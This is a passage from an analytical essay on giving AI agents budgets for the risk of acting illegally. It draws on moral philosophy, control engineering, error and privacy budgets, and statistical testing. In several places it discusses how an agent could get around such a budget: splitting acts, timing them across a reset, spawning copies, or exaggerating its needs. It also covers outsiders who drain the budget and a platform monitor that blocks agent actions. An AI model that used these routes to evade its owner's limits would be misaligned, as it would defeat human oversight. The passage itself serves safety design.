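If there is a 50% chance that he promised, painting is never behind the game in any row and is ahead in some, so he has to paint. At 49%, the game is ahead in one row, so dominance no longer rules it out. The threshold is lower if he is unsure that he would enjoy the game, and it falls to 40% if there is a one-in-three chance that his team loses and he has a miserable afternoon.

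A threshold near 50% is far too lax for serious wrongs. It would let a judge punish a defendant who had a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney accepts that the argument sets only a minimum standard, which other principles may tighten, and that this standard is the same for white lies and killing. The argument also does not support a limit as low as 1%, so an owner who wants one needs other grounds.

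To deal with agglomeration, Tarsney proposes *Minimalism*, the view that a moral theory should evaluate each choice separately and that the verdict on a series follows from the verdicts on the choices in it. If the sniper may shoot the first skier and may shoot the second, then she may shoot both. The chance that at least one is innocent is irrelevant, even though it would be about 74% with each skier just under the 50% threshold. Tarsney argues that this fits absolutism, which usually forbids a person to tell one lie even to prevent herself from telling five later.

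Smith and Jackson give a further case, in which the sniper can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney replies that she still makes two choices, because she could have shot either skier alone. But if she can only shoot both or neither, she has one choice, and its risk is above the threshold. So she may shoot both skiers with one bullet only if she could also have shot either one alone. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive.

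A cumulative budget handles the case of the two bullets better than Minimalism does. The chance of killing an innocent person is the same whether the sniper uses one bullet or two, so the sniper uses the same amount of the budget. An agent that limits its total risk gains nothing by splitting a risky act into several small ones, whereas under Minimalism it could avoid any threshold by doing so.

### A lifetime allowance of risk

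Tarsney's objection to a budget comes in an argument against absolutism that proceeds by small steps:

1. A person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others.
2. If so, a thousand people may each do this separately, with different potential victims.
3. If so, one person may do it a thousand times in the course of her life.
4. If so, she may do all thousand acts at once.
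5. If so, she may do them by pressing a single button.
6. If so, she may press the button even if it is her only choice, with no way to run the risks one by one.
7. If so, she may press it even if exactly ten innocent people are certain to die.
8. If so, she may press it even if she knows their names.

She may therefore kill ten innocent people for certain to save ten thousand, and absolutism is false. Anyone who wants to keep absolutism must reject one of the steps. At the second step, a thousand independent 1% risks already give a 99.996% chance of killing at least one innocent person.

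Someone who believes in a cumulative budget would reject the third step. Tarsney finds that implausible, because it would allow one person to take a risk but forbid another from taking it merely for having used up more of her lifetime "moral risk budget". He thinks the sixth step is the least bad place for an absolutist to stop.

His objection is persuasive partly because each act saves ten people. A budget would let the last ten die because of what their rescuer did years earlier, which is hard to defend. The furniture agent's doubtful acts mostly earn money for its owner, so less is lost when it stops. But people resist lifetime allowances even when the benefit is private. Every car journey carries a small risk of killing someone, yet few would say that a driver must give up driving because she has covered more miles than her neighbours.

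The legal scholar Charles Fried suggested in 1970 that people who live together share a pool of risk. Each person may draw on it to expose others to some danger, within limits that depend on how serious the person's purposes are. This fits driving well, since drivers expose one another to similar risks and all gain from being able to travel. The furniture firm is a weaker fit because a customer who might be paying an unlawful fee gets no matching freedom to take chances with the firm's rights, so it is not clear that the firm has any pool to draw on.

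Most of these objections concern what makes an act right or wrong, but a budget may have a more modest purpose. Lee-Stronach distinguishes a *decision rule*, which determines what is right, from a *decision procedure*, a practical method for reliably doing what is right. If a budget is a decision rule, its defenders have to explain why the last act is wrong when an identical earlier one was not. If it is a decision procedure, it can forbid an act that would have been right, provided that the agent does better overall with the budget than without it. The owner of the furniture firm might adopt a budget for reasons that don't imply the hundredth photograph is morally worse than the first: the agent's estimates could be too low, she cannot review every act herself, or the firm could lose its licence over a single violation.

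## What an agent does when its budget runs out

An owner who adopts a budget for practical reasons must also decide what the agent should do after using it up. Suppose the furniture agent has a budget of 1% for one day, and each of its routine acts has a 0.02% chance of being illegal. It performs ten of these acts an hour from 9 a.m., so it uses up the budget after 50 acts, at 2 p.m. At 3 p.m., a supplier warns that the bolts on a swing seat may snap. The agent could email the 300 customers who bought one. It estimates a 0.05% chance that the email would be illegal, because a few of those customers have told the firm never to contact them again.

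The email would bring the day's total risk to 1.05%, which is over budget, so the agent may not send it. Compounding the risks exactly instead of adding them frees only about 0.005%, which is far too little. If the supplier had written earlier, the agent could have sent the email after 47 routine acts, when 0.06% was left, but not after 48.

### Depletion and paralysis

*Depletion* is the state in which the remaining budget is too small for any further risky act. How much this matters depends on what the agent can still do:

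- **A safe act remains.** The agent can update the stock list, or draft tomorrow's catalogue for someone else to approve.
- **Only inaction remains.** Every useful act carries some doubt, so the agent waits. The firm loses sales, but waiting is legal.
- **Inaction is itself risky or illegal.** European data-protection law generally gives a firm 72 hours to report a serious leak of customer data, and a firm that has taken payment for a bench has to deliver it.

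An agent that can do nothing useful is in *paralysis*. When waiting is legal, this is merely wasteful. The swing seat case may be worse. Suppose there is a 40% chance that product-safety law requires the firm to warn buyers that day. Silence is then 800 times as likely to be illegal as the email. But if the ledger counts only acts against the budget, an agent with no budget left stays silent. If the ledger counts omissions too, the agent has no permitted option, like the doctor who had to choose between two dangerous drugs.

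### Keeping an allowed step available

Control engineers try to prevent a system from ever getting into this position. A controller that replans at every step is *recursively feasible* if having an allowed plan now guarantees that it will have one at the next step.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) shows how to achieve this for a self-driving car. Each plan consists of a short intended stretch of driving, followed by an emergency manoeuvre that would take the car from there to a safe state. The car follows the plan only if the planner has verified that neither part can cross any place that other road users might reach. If the planner can't verify a new plan, it adjusts the intended stretch towards the emergency manoeuvre. If that fails too, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre that the planner verified one step earlier, so the car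 always follows a path already proved safe.

The proof needs a safe starting point. The calculation of where other road users could go must also be either exact or cautious, as *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) points out for a similar planner. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the idea to a car in which a language model makes the driving decisions. A parallel calculation keeps a fail-safe manoeuvre ready, which must end in a state that stays safe indefinitely.

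Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish reactive planners, which switch to a fallback after something has gone wrong, from proactive ones, which keep several responses open while the outcome is uncertain. A proactive planner approaches a junction in a way that lets the car either continue or stop, depending on whether another car turns across its path. The furniture agent could plan in the morning for a recall or a data leak, since the owner knows that such things happen but not when. Zheng and colleagues also find that engineers typically have formal guarantees for physical hazards, but rely heavily on testing for unusual situations and for hazards that depend on what something means. Unexpected legal demands are much more like the hazards that rely on testing than like physical ones.

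### When bad luck leaves no allowed plan

These guarantees assume a limit on the size of disturbances. Without one, a disturbance can push a system so far off course that no allowed plan exists. Some controllers then plan from the position they had predicted instead of the one they measured. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, compare this to ignoring a puncture because a puncture was unlikely when the journey began. Their controller plans from the measured position and loosens the constraints, with a penalty that keeps the loosening small. They prove that, on average, the need to loosen the constraints disappears over time.

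A law-following agent can't copy this directly. An engineer can enlarge a vehicle's permitted region by 5%, but running out of alternatives doesn't make an illegal act legal. The agent could only raise the permitted probability of breaking the law. A vehicle can also steer back inside its limits, whereas the risks an agent has already taken still count against its budget.

Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, keep an allowed plan available under a limit on the whole mission. At step k, the controller may adopt a new plan if its chance of finishing safely is at least γ_k times the chance that the old plan now has, where γ_k is at most 1. The old plan always passes this test, so the controller never gets stuck. If the first plan is safe with probability S_0, the whole mission is safe with probability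 at least

γ_1 × γ_2 × … × γ_{N−1} × S_0.

If the first plan is 99.5% safe and the owner requires 99%, for example, ten changes of plan may each give up about 0.05%.

But the remaining chance of safety stays the same only on average. Suppose a plan has a 1% risk at the start of the day and nothing can go wrong before noon. By noon, the remaining risk might be 0.5% on nine days out of ten and 5.5% on the other. On that day the controller may continue despite the 5.5% risk, which a risk ledger would forbid. The owner has to choose between a fixed limit that may leave the agent with no allowed action and a flexible rule that always allows some action but lets the risk rise after bad luck.

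### A fallback for office work

A car can usually pull over. An office agent has a few actions that might serve the same purpose:

- save the work as a draft and pass it to a named person
- send a short reply, in wording that a lawyer has approved, promising an answer by a certain date
- pause an advertising campaign
- leave disputed records as they are, without deleting or sharing them.

A lawyer can check fallback actions in advance, but few stay safe indefinitely. A holding reply to a customer who has asked for her data works only until the legal deadline for answering her. Keeping a record unchanged becomes a problem when the firm has to delete it. The agent therefore needs a fallback for each obligation, preferably before it takes on the obligation.

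Suppose each order involves four acts, each with a 0.02% risk: taking the payment, instructing the carrier, sending the invoice and handling a return. An agent that looks only at its next act could take 50 payments and then have no budget left to deliver anything. If it sets aside 0.08% before accepting each order, it can accept only 12 orders but can complete them all. This is recursive feasibility applied to a risk budget. It covers only the acts that the agent foresees, so a return that turns into a dispute could still require more than the agent set aside.

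### Comparing the responses

The simplest response to the swing-seat problem is to stop, as Pan and colleagues' guard does when its retries fail. This keeps the agent's acts within the limit, but the customers keep using the seats. Stopping halfway through a task can also do damage, for example if the agent has taken a payment but not yet placed the order.

The agent could instead ask a person to approve the email. Approval doesn't make the email any more likely to be legal unless the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't, so the owner should still count the 0.05% risk if she wants to limit the firm's total risk. The reviewer may also be busy, especially if many agents need help at once.

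Waymo's robotaxis had this problem in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was much smaller. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to sort out if remote staff deal with each car separately.

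Legal questions can also arrive in bursts. Suppose a lawyer can answer 12 questions an hour and usually gets six. A new court ruling then prompts the agents she supervises to send 60 an hour for three hours, which leaves 144 questions waiting. Once the rate returns to six an hour, she needs another 24 working hours to clear the backlog. An owner who relies on human review should plan for the worst day, or give the lawyer a way to answer a question once for all the agents that ask it.

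A third possibility is for the agent to choose the option least likely to be illegal, counting inaction as an option. Here it would send the email, since sending it has a 0.05% chance of being illegal and staying silent has a 40% chance. This is sensible when every option carries some risk, but the budget then no longer limits the total risk. Anyone who can persuade the agent that silence is illegal could also get it to do things it would otherwise refuse. A small emergency allowance of, say, 0.1% would permit the warning while still ruling out anything whose legality is seriously in doubt.

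The agent might also borrow 0.05% from the next day's budget. That leaves 0.95%, enough for 47 routine acts instead of 50, which is a small sacrifice for the warning. But if it can make up the difference by borrowing again each day, the limit no longer binds. The owner could cap the debt at 0.2%, so that the total risk never exceeds the sum of the daily budgets by more than that.

Finally, the agent could look for information that reduces its uncertainty. It might cut the email's risk to 0.01% by removing the customers who asked for no contact, but even that exceeds an empty budget. Information is more useful early in the day. If a quick check halved the risk of every routine act, the budget would cover 100 acts instead of 50.

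Letting good news refill the budget, for instance by cancelling the charge for an act once a lawyer confirms that it was legal, would defeat the limit. The agent could perform an act with a 1% risk, wait for confirmation, recover the 1% and do it again, so its total risk could keep growing although the ledger never showed more than 1%.

For the swing seat, the agent should probably remove the customers who opted out and ask the owner for a decision within the hour. If she doesn't answer, it should send the warning using the emergency allowance and report that it has done so.

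### How Google handles a spent error budget

Software companies already run services on budgets that can run out. Google sets a target share of requests that must succeed for each service, and the service's *error budget* is 1 minus that target. With a target of 99.9% and a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 requests may fail. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a sample policy for an online game. The team can release new versions while the service meets its target. If the service has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority problems, until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it.

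Google's engineers don't always apply the freeze so strictly. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) describes a policy under which they block releases only if the 30-day budget is used up and nobody has found the cause. In one scenario, a faulty update to another system makes half of all requests fail for an hour. This uses about 70% of the budget, and ordinary errors take the service over the limit. Releases can continue if the engineers know what went wrong and think it unlikely to recur.

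Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, call a release freeze a last resort. Changes accumulate during the freeze, so failures often surge the week after. They suggest giving product managers a "silver bullet", a rarely used right to override the freeze for a critical release. Each use counts as a failure that the team must analyse. They also expect teams to resume releases only once about 20% of the budget is available again. Google's *Embracing Risk* recommends slowing releases before the budget runs out, which is gentler than a sudden stop.

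The furniture firm could adopt much of this by giving the owner a few overrides a year, each followed by a review, and making the agent more selective once it has used half its budget. The agent should also drop stale tasks instead of saving them up, since a backlog of 200 routine acts would use four days' budget.

But the analogy with illegality fails in several ways. Google's monitoring counts actual failures soon after they happen, whereas many illegal acts are never discovered. A release freeze also removes much of the risk while leaving the service running, since changes cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Thurgood. When the furniture agent stops acting, its customers lose the service.

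Google also treats its reliability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because extra reliability takes effort away from new features. A team that struggles to launch features may loosen the target. A firm can't loosen the law the way it can loosen its own risk limit, and it has no reason to regret breaking the law less often than its budget allowed. Even for Google, some failures are too serious to treat as ordinary errors. *Embracing Risk* gives the example of an address book that shows one user's private contacts to another, and says it would be appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers fix it. Many violations of the law are more like that failure than like a page that doesn't load.

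### Trivial tasks that use up the budget

The furniture agent, like the doctor who treated the rash first, used up its budget on minor work before something important came up. The owner can prevent this by reserving part of the budget. If she sets aside 0.2% for urgent acts, the agent can still take 40 routine acts, plus up to four urgent ones at 0.05% each. On a day with no urgent acts, the firm gives up ten routine acts and gets nothing in return. Whether the reserve is worthwhile depends on how often urgent acts arise and how much they are worth. Suppose a routine act is worth $2 and a timely warning $500. Reserving enough for one warning means giving up three routine acts, or $6, so this is worthwhile if the chance of needing the warning that day is above 1.2%.

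She could also require each act to be worth a minimum amount per unit of risk. At those prices, a routine act is worth $1 for every 0.01% of risk and the warning is worth $100. With a minimum of $5 per 0.01%, the agent would leave the routine acts to a person and save its budget for more valuable ones. The minimum could fall towards the end of the day, as less time remains for something urgent to arrive.

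### Outsiders who drain the budget

An outsider can also exhaust the budget on purpose. A competitor can shut the agent down for the day by sending 50 plausible enquiries that each lead it to take an act with a 0.02% risk. Neither the enquiries nor the agent's acts need to be illegal. The attacker could use fewer messages by making each act look riskier, for example by claiming to be a minor or hinting at a dispute over consent.

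Thurgood's policy covers a similar case. If load tests or security testers used up the error budget, the team may keep working on new features instead of switching to reliability work. Errors that only testers saw didn't harm ordinary users. But the furniture firm can't disregard its legal risk in the same way, because an illegal act is still illegal even if the person who requested it meant to waste the budget.

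It can instead limit how much of the budget each source may use. If each customer's requests may use at most 0.1% a day, one person can trigger only five routine acts. An attacker with ten email addresses could still use the full 1%, so the owner also needs a combined limit for all new contacts, perhaps 0.3%. Existing customers, the owner's instructions and legal duties would share the other 0.7%. When the new contacts' share runs out, the agent sends them a standard lawyer-approved reply and passes anything unusual to a person.

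Google divides Bigtable, its storage system, in a similar way. It runs separate clusters for users who need an immediate answer and users who want to process as much data as possible. When a risk budget is divided, though, one part can run out while another goes unused. Pan and colleagues found that smaller budgets block more dangerous steps but may also reject more harmless ones, and splitting a budget into many small ones is likely to have the same effect.

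Legal duties are the hardest to protect because outsiders can trigger some of them. Anyone whose data the firm holds can ask for a copy, and the firm normally has to answer. If hundreds of people ask in one week, the agent can't ignore them once the share of the budget set aside for these requests is gone. European law lets a firm refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, but deciding which ones qualify is another uncertain legal judgment. The firm would need a person with enough time to take over those requests and meet the deadlines.

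## Reset periods, parallel copies and the scope of a budget

The furniture agent has so far started each morning with a full budget of 1%. If it uses the whole budget every day and the days are independent, the chance of at least one violation within a year is 1 − 0.99^365, or about 97%. To interpret the 1% figure, the owner therefore needs to know how often the budget resets and which agents draw on it.

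| A 1% budget resets | Chance of a violation in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 97% | Almost 100% |
| Every month | 11.4% | 70% |
| Every year | 1% | 9.6% |

The figures are lower if the same legal doubt recurs in every period. An owner who wants to keep the risk over ten years to at most 1%, however the monthly risks are related, can allow only about 0.008% a month, which is less than half the risk of one routine act.

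### A budget that never resets

Could the owner set a limit that lasts forever? The permitted risks would have to shrink so fast that even an endless series of them had a sum of at most Δ. One schedule allows act number t a risk of

δ_t = 6Δ/(π²t²).

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6, so these shares sum to exactly Δ. With Δ at 1%, the first act may carry a risk of 0.61%, the tenth 0.006% and the hundredth 0.00006%. The furniture agent could publish a photograph carrying a 0.2% risk if that were its first act, but not if it were its second.

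A different schedule would not help much. If every doubtful act carries a risk of at least 0.1%, a budget of 1% covers at most ten of them, however the agent spaces them out. The budget is then permanently used up, and an agent whose useful work always involves some doubt can do no more of it. Counting the risk of each legal question only once delays this, but every new customer brings new doubts about facts.

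Control engineers can also set one limit for an endless future by giving later steps less weight. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018) limit the weighted sum of the violation probabilities of all future steps. Their controller can then always find an allowed plan, even if disturbances can be arbitrarily large. For a legal prohibition, this discounting is as dangerous as discounting expected costs. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, a deliberate crime planned for 459 steps ahead adds just under 0.01 to the total, so today's plan may include it.

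An owner who wants the agent to keep working therefore has to accept that the budget will reset and that total risk will keep growing. She can at least base the reset period on something outside the agent, such as the time between audits or the twelve-month period for counting calls under the American do-not-call rule.

### Behaviour near a reset

Suppose the budget is 1% a month, and on the last evening of January the agent has 0.4% left. It could publish two photographs that would earn the firm a dollar each, and each has a 0.2% chance of causing a violation. Earlier in the month the agent would have saved the budget for something more valuable, but the unused risk is about to expire, so an agent that maximizes only profit will publish both. If it would otherwise have used 0.6% a month, using the full 1% every month raises the year's chance of a violation from 7% to 11.4%, for almost no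 gain. The owner can prevent this by requiring a minimum value per unit of risk that stays above zero until the budget resets.

An agent that has already used up its budget has an incentive to do the opposite and hold its doubtful emails until 1 February. Waiting does not make the emails more likely to be legal. It is useful if a lawyer determines in the meantime whether they are. Otherwise it only postpones the risk, and a customer who is owed a refund waits for no good reason.

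The agent can also split a plan across the reset. A mailing with a total risk of 1.6% is over budget, but the agent could send half on 31 January and half on 1 February. Charging the whole mailing to the month it starts in would prevent this. A budget that resets with each task is even easier to get round, because the agent may be able to declare one task finished and begin another. Replanning can also reset the budget by accident.

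A *rolling window* limits the risk in any 30 consecutive days instead of in each calendar month. Risk that the agent takes on 3 January stops counting against the budget on 2 February. A rolling window prevents the agent from taking a 1% risk just before a month ends and another 1% just after, which a monthly budget of 1% would allow and which would bring the total to 2% within minutes. The unused balance also never expires all at once. But the long-run total is hardly any lower, since an agent that uses 1% every 30 days still reaches about 12% in a year. And an agent that uses its whole budget in one day has to wait 30 days, then gets it all back at once.

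### How privacy budgets renew

Engineers who protect personal data face the same choice. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much an output, such as a published statistic or a report from a phone, can reveal about one person. With a limit of ε, called the *privacy loss*, changing that person's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Losses from separate outputs add up, so engineers set a *privacy budget* for the total and deduct each loss from it, much as a risk ledger deducts probabilities.

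Apple introduced differential privacy in 2016 to collect data about such things as new words and emoji. It published few details, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the budget from the software itself. Each item had a loss of only 1 or 2, which is a common range in research. But the system allowed several items a day:

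| Type of data | Loss per item | Items added to the allowance each day | Permitted loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

A loss of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7, while a loss of 16 allows a factor of almost 9 million. The total allowance also grew by 16 every day, so the permitted loss after a year was 365 times 16, with no lifetime limit. Tang and colleagues objected that users could not discover any of this without reverse-engineering the software, and that Apple could raise the limits without telling anyone. The daily allowance for new words doubled between two versions of macOS.

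The links feature did not yet seem to work on Macs, which lowered the maximum loss there to 6 a day. The reports also contained no names or device numbers, and Tang and colleagues thought it worth investigating how much this reduced the danger.

Unused allowance rolled over. In one example, a user types no emoji for 20 days and then types two in each of ten languages. The computer sends ten of them in its next report and ten the day after, with a loss of 10 each time, although the emoji allowance grows by only 1 a day. Rollover removes the incentive to use up a budget before it lapses, but it also allows a very risky day after a quiet period. With a 1% daily budget and unlimited rollover, the furniture agent could take a 30% risk after a month without work. A cap on the balance, say 2%, would prevent most of this buildup.

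Other privacy systems renew the budget by bringing in new data. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (2021) and *DPack* (2022) divide incoming data into blocks, for example by week, and give each block its own budget, which is never restored once analysts have used it up. Renewal matters most for systems that answer questions indefinitely. *But Can You Use It?* (2024) points out that such a system eventually becomes "defunct" under a fixed budget unless analysts move on to new data.

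The furniture firm could attach budgets to customers in the same way. Each new customer would bring a budget of, say, 0.1% that never resets. The firm's total risk would still grow with its customer base, but no customer would face more than a 0.1% chance of being treated illegally by the agent. A new customer is a better reason to add budget than a new month, because the added risk falls on someone who has not yet borne any. The drawback is that loyal customers would use up their budgets. If each order carries a 0.02% risk, the agent could handle five orders from one person, and an employee would have to take the sixth.

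### A budget that refills on success

Statisticians have a kind of budget that refills when things go well. A researcher who tests many hypotheses will sometimes make a false discovery, reporting an effect that does not exist. The researcher chooses a level α_j for test j, which caps the chance of a false discovery in that test if there is no effect. Under *alpha-spending*, the levels sum to at most α, so by the union bound the chance of any false discovery is also at most α, perhaps 5%. But this budget can only fall, and the researcher eventually reaches what *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) calls "alpha-death".

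Foster and Stine devised *alpha-investing* to avoid this. As *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) describes the rule, the researcher starts with a balance of α × η, where η is a constant, often 1 − α. A test at level α_j that finds nothing reduces the balance by α_j/(1 − α_j), and a discovery adds a reward of up to α.

With α at 5% and η at 0.95, the balance starts at 4.75%. Each test at the 1% level that yields no discovery lowers the balance by 1.01 percentage points, so four such tests leave 0.71%, too little for a fifth. If the fourth test yields a discovery instead, the balance rises to 6.72%, enough for six more tests.

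The reward changes what the method guarantees. Alpha-investing does not limit the chance of any false discovery. It limits a ratio, which *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) defines as

(expected false discoveries) / (expected discoveries + η) ≤ α.

A researcher who expects 1,000 discoveries may therefore expect about 50 false ones. The older kind of guarantee holds only when there are no real effects to find, as *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) explains. Every discovery is then false, and with η set to 1 − α, the inequality limits the expected number of false discoveries to α.

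*Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) shows that the balance can also grow without limit. In one example, an investing rule made eight false discoveries after conditions changed during the series of tests. An agent with a long record of lawful acts could similarly have a large balance when a new statute makes its old estimates useless.

### What could earn back a risk of illegality

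The legal equivalent of a discovery would presumably be an act that proves lawful. If each lawful act earned the agent more budget, the number of violations it could expect to commit would grow with the amount of lawful work it did. It could also earn budget by doing thousands of trivially safe things. Scientists can accept a fixed share of errors because people often use a list of discoveries as a whole, and a list that is 95% right is valuable. A customer who pays an unlawful fee, however, doesn't benefit from the lawful fees the agent charged others.

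Several other events look like reasons for a refund, and a few of them are:

- **The act never took effect.** If the agent reserves 0.05% for an email and the owner cancels it before it goes out, the risk never arose, so the ledger should restore the 0.05%. If the email has already gone out, deleting the copy in the outbox changes nothing.
- **The agent counted the same doubt twice.** Suppose it charged 1% for each of ten fees and then noticed that all ten depend on one clause. The correct charge was 1%, so it can recover 9%. This corrects the arithmetic and does not depend on whether the clause turns out to be legal.
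- **A lawyer approves a practice.** Approval makes later acts cheaper but, as with the swing-seat agent's budget, should not refund earlier ones.
- **The firm repays an unlawful fee.** Repayment reduces the harm, so it could count towards a limit on harm. The fee was still illegal, so it cannot count towards a limit on violations.

The ledger may therefore correct a charge that was wrong when the agent made it, but it should not credit the agent for good luck or good conduct. Under this rule the agent can earn much less than a statistician can, and it will still need resets.

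### Thirty thousand agents at once

A company can fit years of work into a single day by running many copies of an agent. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the main internal platform of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, 2026). If each of that many agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation on a given day, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one violation that day is

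1 − 0.9999^30,000,

or 95%. The expected number of violations is three.

If all the copies instead share the same doubt about one statute, the chance of any violation is only 0.01%, but a violation would mean 30,000 at once. To keep the day's total risk at 1% regardless of how the doubts are correlated, each agent's risk can be at most one in three million. A developer would need about nine million independent trials without a violation to support that figure, using the earlier rule (three divided by the rate).

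### What counts as one agent

To give each agent a budget, the owner must decide what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household whose AI agent starts seventeen copies of itself and enlists several other models to speed up the internet connection. Three months later, investigators discover that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Nobody can tell which AI authorised this, or even how many AIs took part.

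If every copy gets its own 1% risk budget, the chance that at least one of the original and its seventeen copies commits a violation is 16.5%. Worse, an agent that has used up its budget could start a new copy and have it perform the next doubtful act. A copy should therefore draw on the remaining budget of the agent that started it.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of identity. "Thin" identity connects each AI's act to a human who is responsible for it. "Thick" identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties reach the one that misbehaved. They illustrate the second problem with twins who are each content if either gets what she wants. Punishing only one twin deters neither, because the other can carry on. The same is true of two AI copies with the same goal if an empty budget stops only one of them.

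If a budget belongs to the firm, every act for the firm reduces the same balance, whichever copy of the agent performs it. The budget therefore needs only thin identity, meaning a reliable record of who is behind each act. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. Each of its acts would have to carry a digital certificate, and the managing AI could give its subordinates limited permissions. A risk budget could be attached to the certificate, but an owner with several A-corps would then have several budgets, so the limit would have to apply to each owner's A-corps combined.

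### Whose budget it is

The same 1% a month means very different things for different holders:

| Holder | What a 1% monthly limit allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy | A firm with 100 copies has a 63% chance of a violation, if they are independent | More copies bring more budget |
| Each firm that uses the agent | With a million firms, up to 10,000 expected violations a month | A firm can split into several |
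| The developer, for all its users | With a million firms, 0.000001% for each | Hardly any doubtful act is possible, and one firm can use up everyone's share |
| Society, for all agents | Even less for each firm | Somebody must measure and divide the risk of every agent in use |

The firm should probably hold the budget in most cases, since its owner can oversee the work and pays for the violations. The developer still needs its own limit for errors that all copies share. Suppose every copy of a model reads a statute the same way, with a 1% chance that the reading is wrong. Each of a million firms could count that risk and stay within its budget, but if the reading is wrong, they all break the law together. Only the developer can see how many firms rely on that reading.

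A society-wide limit on the chance of *any* violation is useless, because with so many agents that chance is close to 100% whatever each one does. A legislator would do better to limit the expected number of violations, or their rate per million acts, and to set separate limits for different kinds of harm.

### Sharing one budget

The simplest way to share a budget is to divide it in advance. Ten copies with a joint risk budget of 1% get 0.1% each and don't need to communicate after that. But one copy may use up its share while another has some left. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025) moves unused risk between robots, much as the earlier method moved it between steps. The planner gives robots that cannot find an allowed path the minimum risk they need and deducts it from robots with a surplus.

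Suppose three copies share a 1% risk budget and start with about 0.33% each. One needs 0.5%, and the others need 0.1% and 0.2%. The first is short by about 0.17%, but the others have about 0.37% to spare between them, so all three can go ahead. The method works because a single planner calculates every robot's needs. Copies that report their own needs might exaggerate them to get more budget.

The copies could instead draw on a single central ledger. But if 100 copies read a balance of 0.05% at the same moment, and each then performs an act with a 0.05% risk, together they take a 5% risk. Each copy must therefore reserve the amount it needs before acting, and the ledger must process the reservations one at a time. If the ledger is unavailable, the copies have to stop or fall back on small shares they received in advance.

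A security monitor already checks every agent action on Anthropic's platform before it takes effect, usually within seconds, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked over 21,000, about one in 47,000. Anthropic designed its monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. A similar checkpoint could deduct legal risk from a shared budget, but it would need an estimate of the risk of each act. Even if only one decision in a million raised a legal doubt, a billion decisions a month would include 1,000 doubtful acts, and a 1% monthly limit would leave an average of 0.001% for each.

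A central ledger also helps when copies face the same unsettled legal question. It can count the risk from that question once against the budget and cap the number of acts across the firm that depend on the answer. If each of 100 copies instead applied its own cap of ten texts, the firm could send 1,000 texts based on one untested reading of a statute.

Someone must also decide which copy goes first. A ledger that grants every request as it arrives may have nothing left for later ones. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* identifies this problem in standard methods for sharing computing power. Unlike processor time, which renews every second, a privacy budget is gone once used. *DPack* tries to fit in as many tasks as possible, which can conflict with fairness. Under that approach, if the copies share a 1% budget, ten small tasks at 0.1% each would use all of it and leave nothing for a contract review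 that needs 0.6%, even if the review mattered more than all ten.

Outsiders can drain a shared budget too. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a planned web standard for measuring whether advertisements lead to sales. Under the standard, browsers would keep a separate privacy budget for each advertiser. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that these separate guarantees can fail even if advertisers never collude, because one advertiser's results may influence which advertisement a person sees next, which changes the data another advertiser measures. They therefore recommend a single budget for all advertisers.

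Separate risk ledgers avoid this failure because the copies' probabilities add up to a valid bound even when one copy's acts affect another's. But the recommended remedy creates a problem that any shared ledger has. An attacker can set up thousands of fake websites and use up a person's whole budget. Tholoniat and colleagues propose limits for each site and a cap on how many sites can draw on the budget after a single genuine user action, such as a click. The damage then grows with the number of genuine actions rather than the number of fake sites. The draft standard now includes this method.

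The furniture firm could apply the same idea to the attacker with ten email addresses. An address is free to create, so having one should not entitle anyone to a share of the budget. The firm could instead grant a share for each paid order, so an attacker would have to pay for many orders to drain the budget.

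## Whether legal prohibitions can be treated as budgets

Privacy engineers can use a budget because their rules allow a small loss of privacy in return for useful statistics. A law against fraud allows no fraud, so an owner who gives her agent a budget for the risk of breaking the law needs a reason to think that such a budget is compatible with a prohibition.

### The argument for a budget

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

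1. An agent that may take no risk of illegality can do almost nothing.
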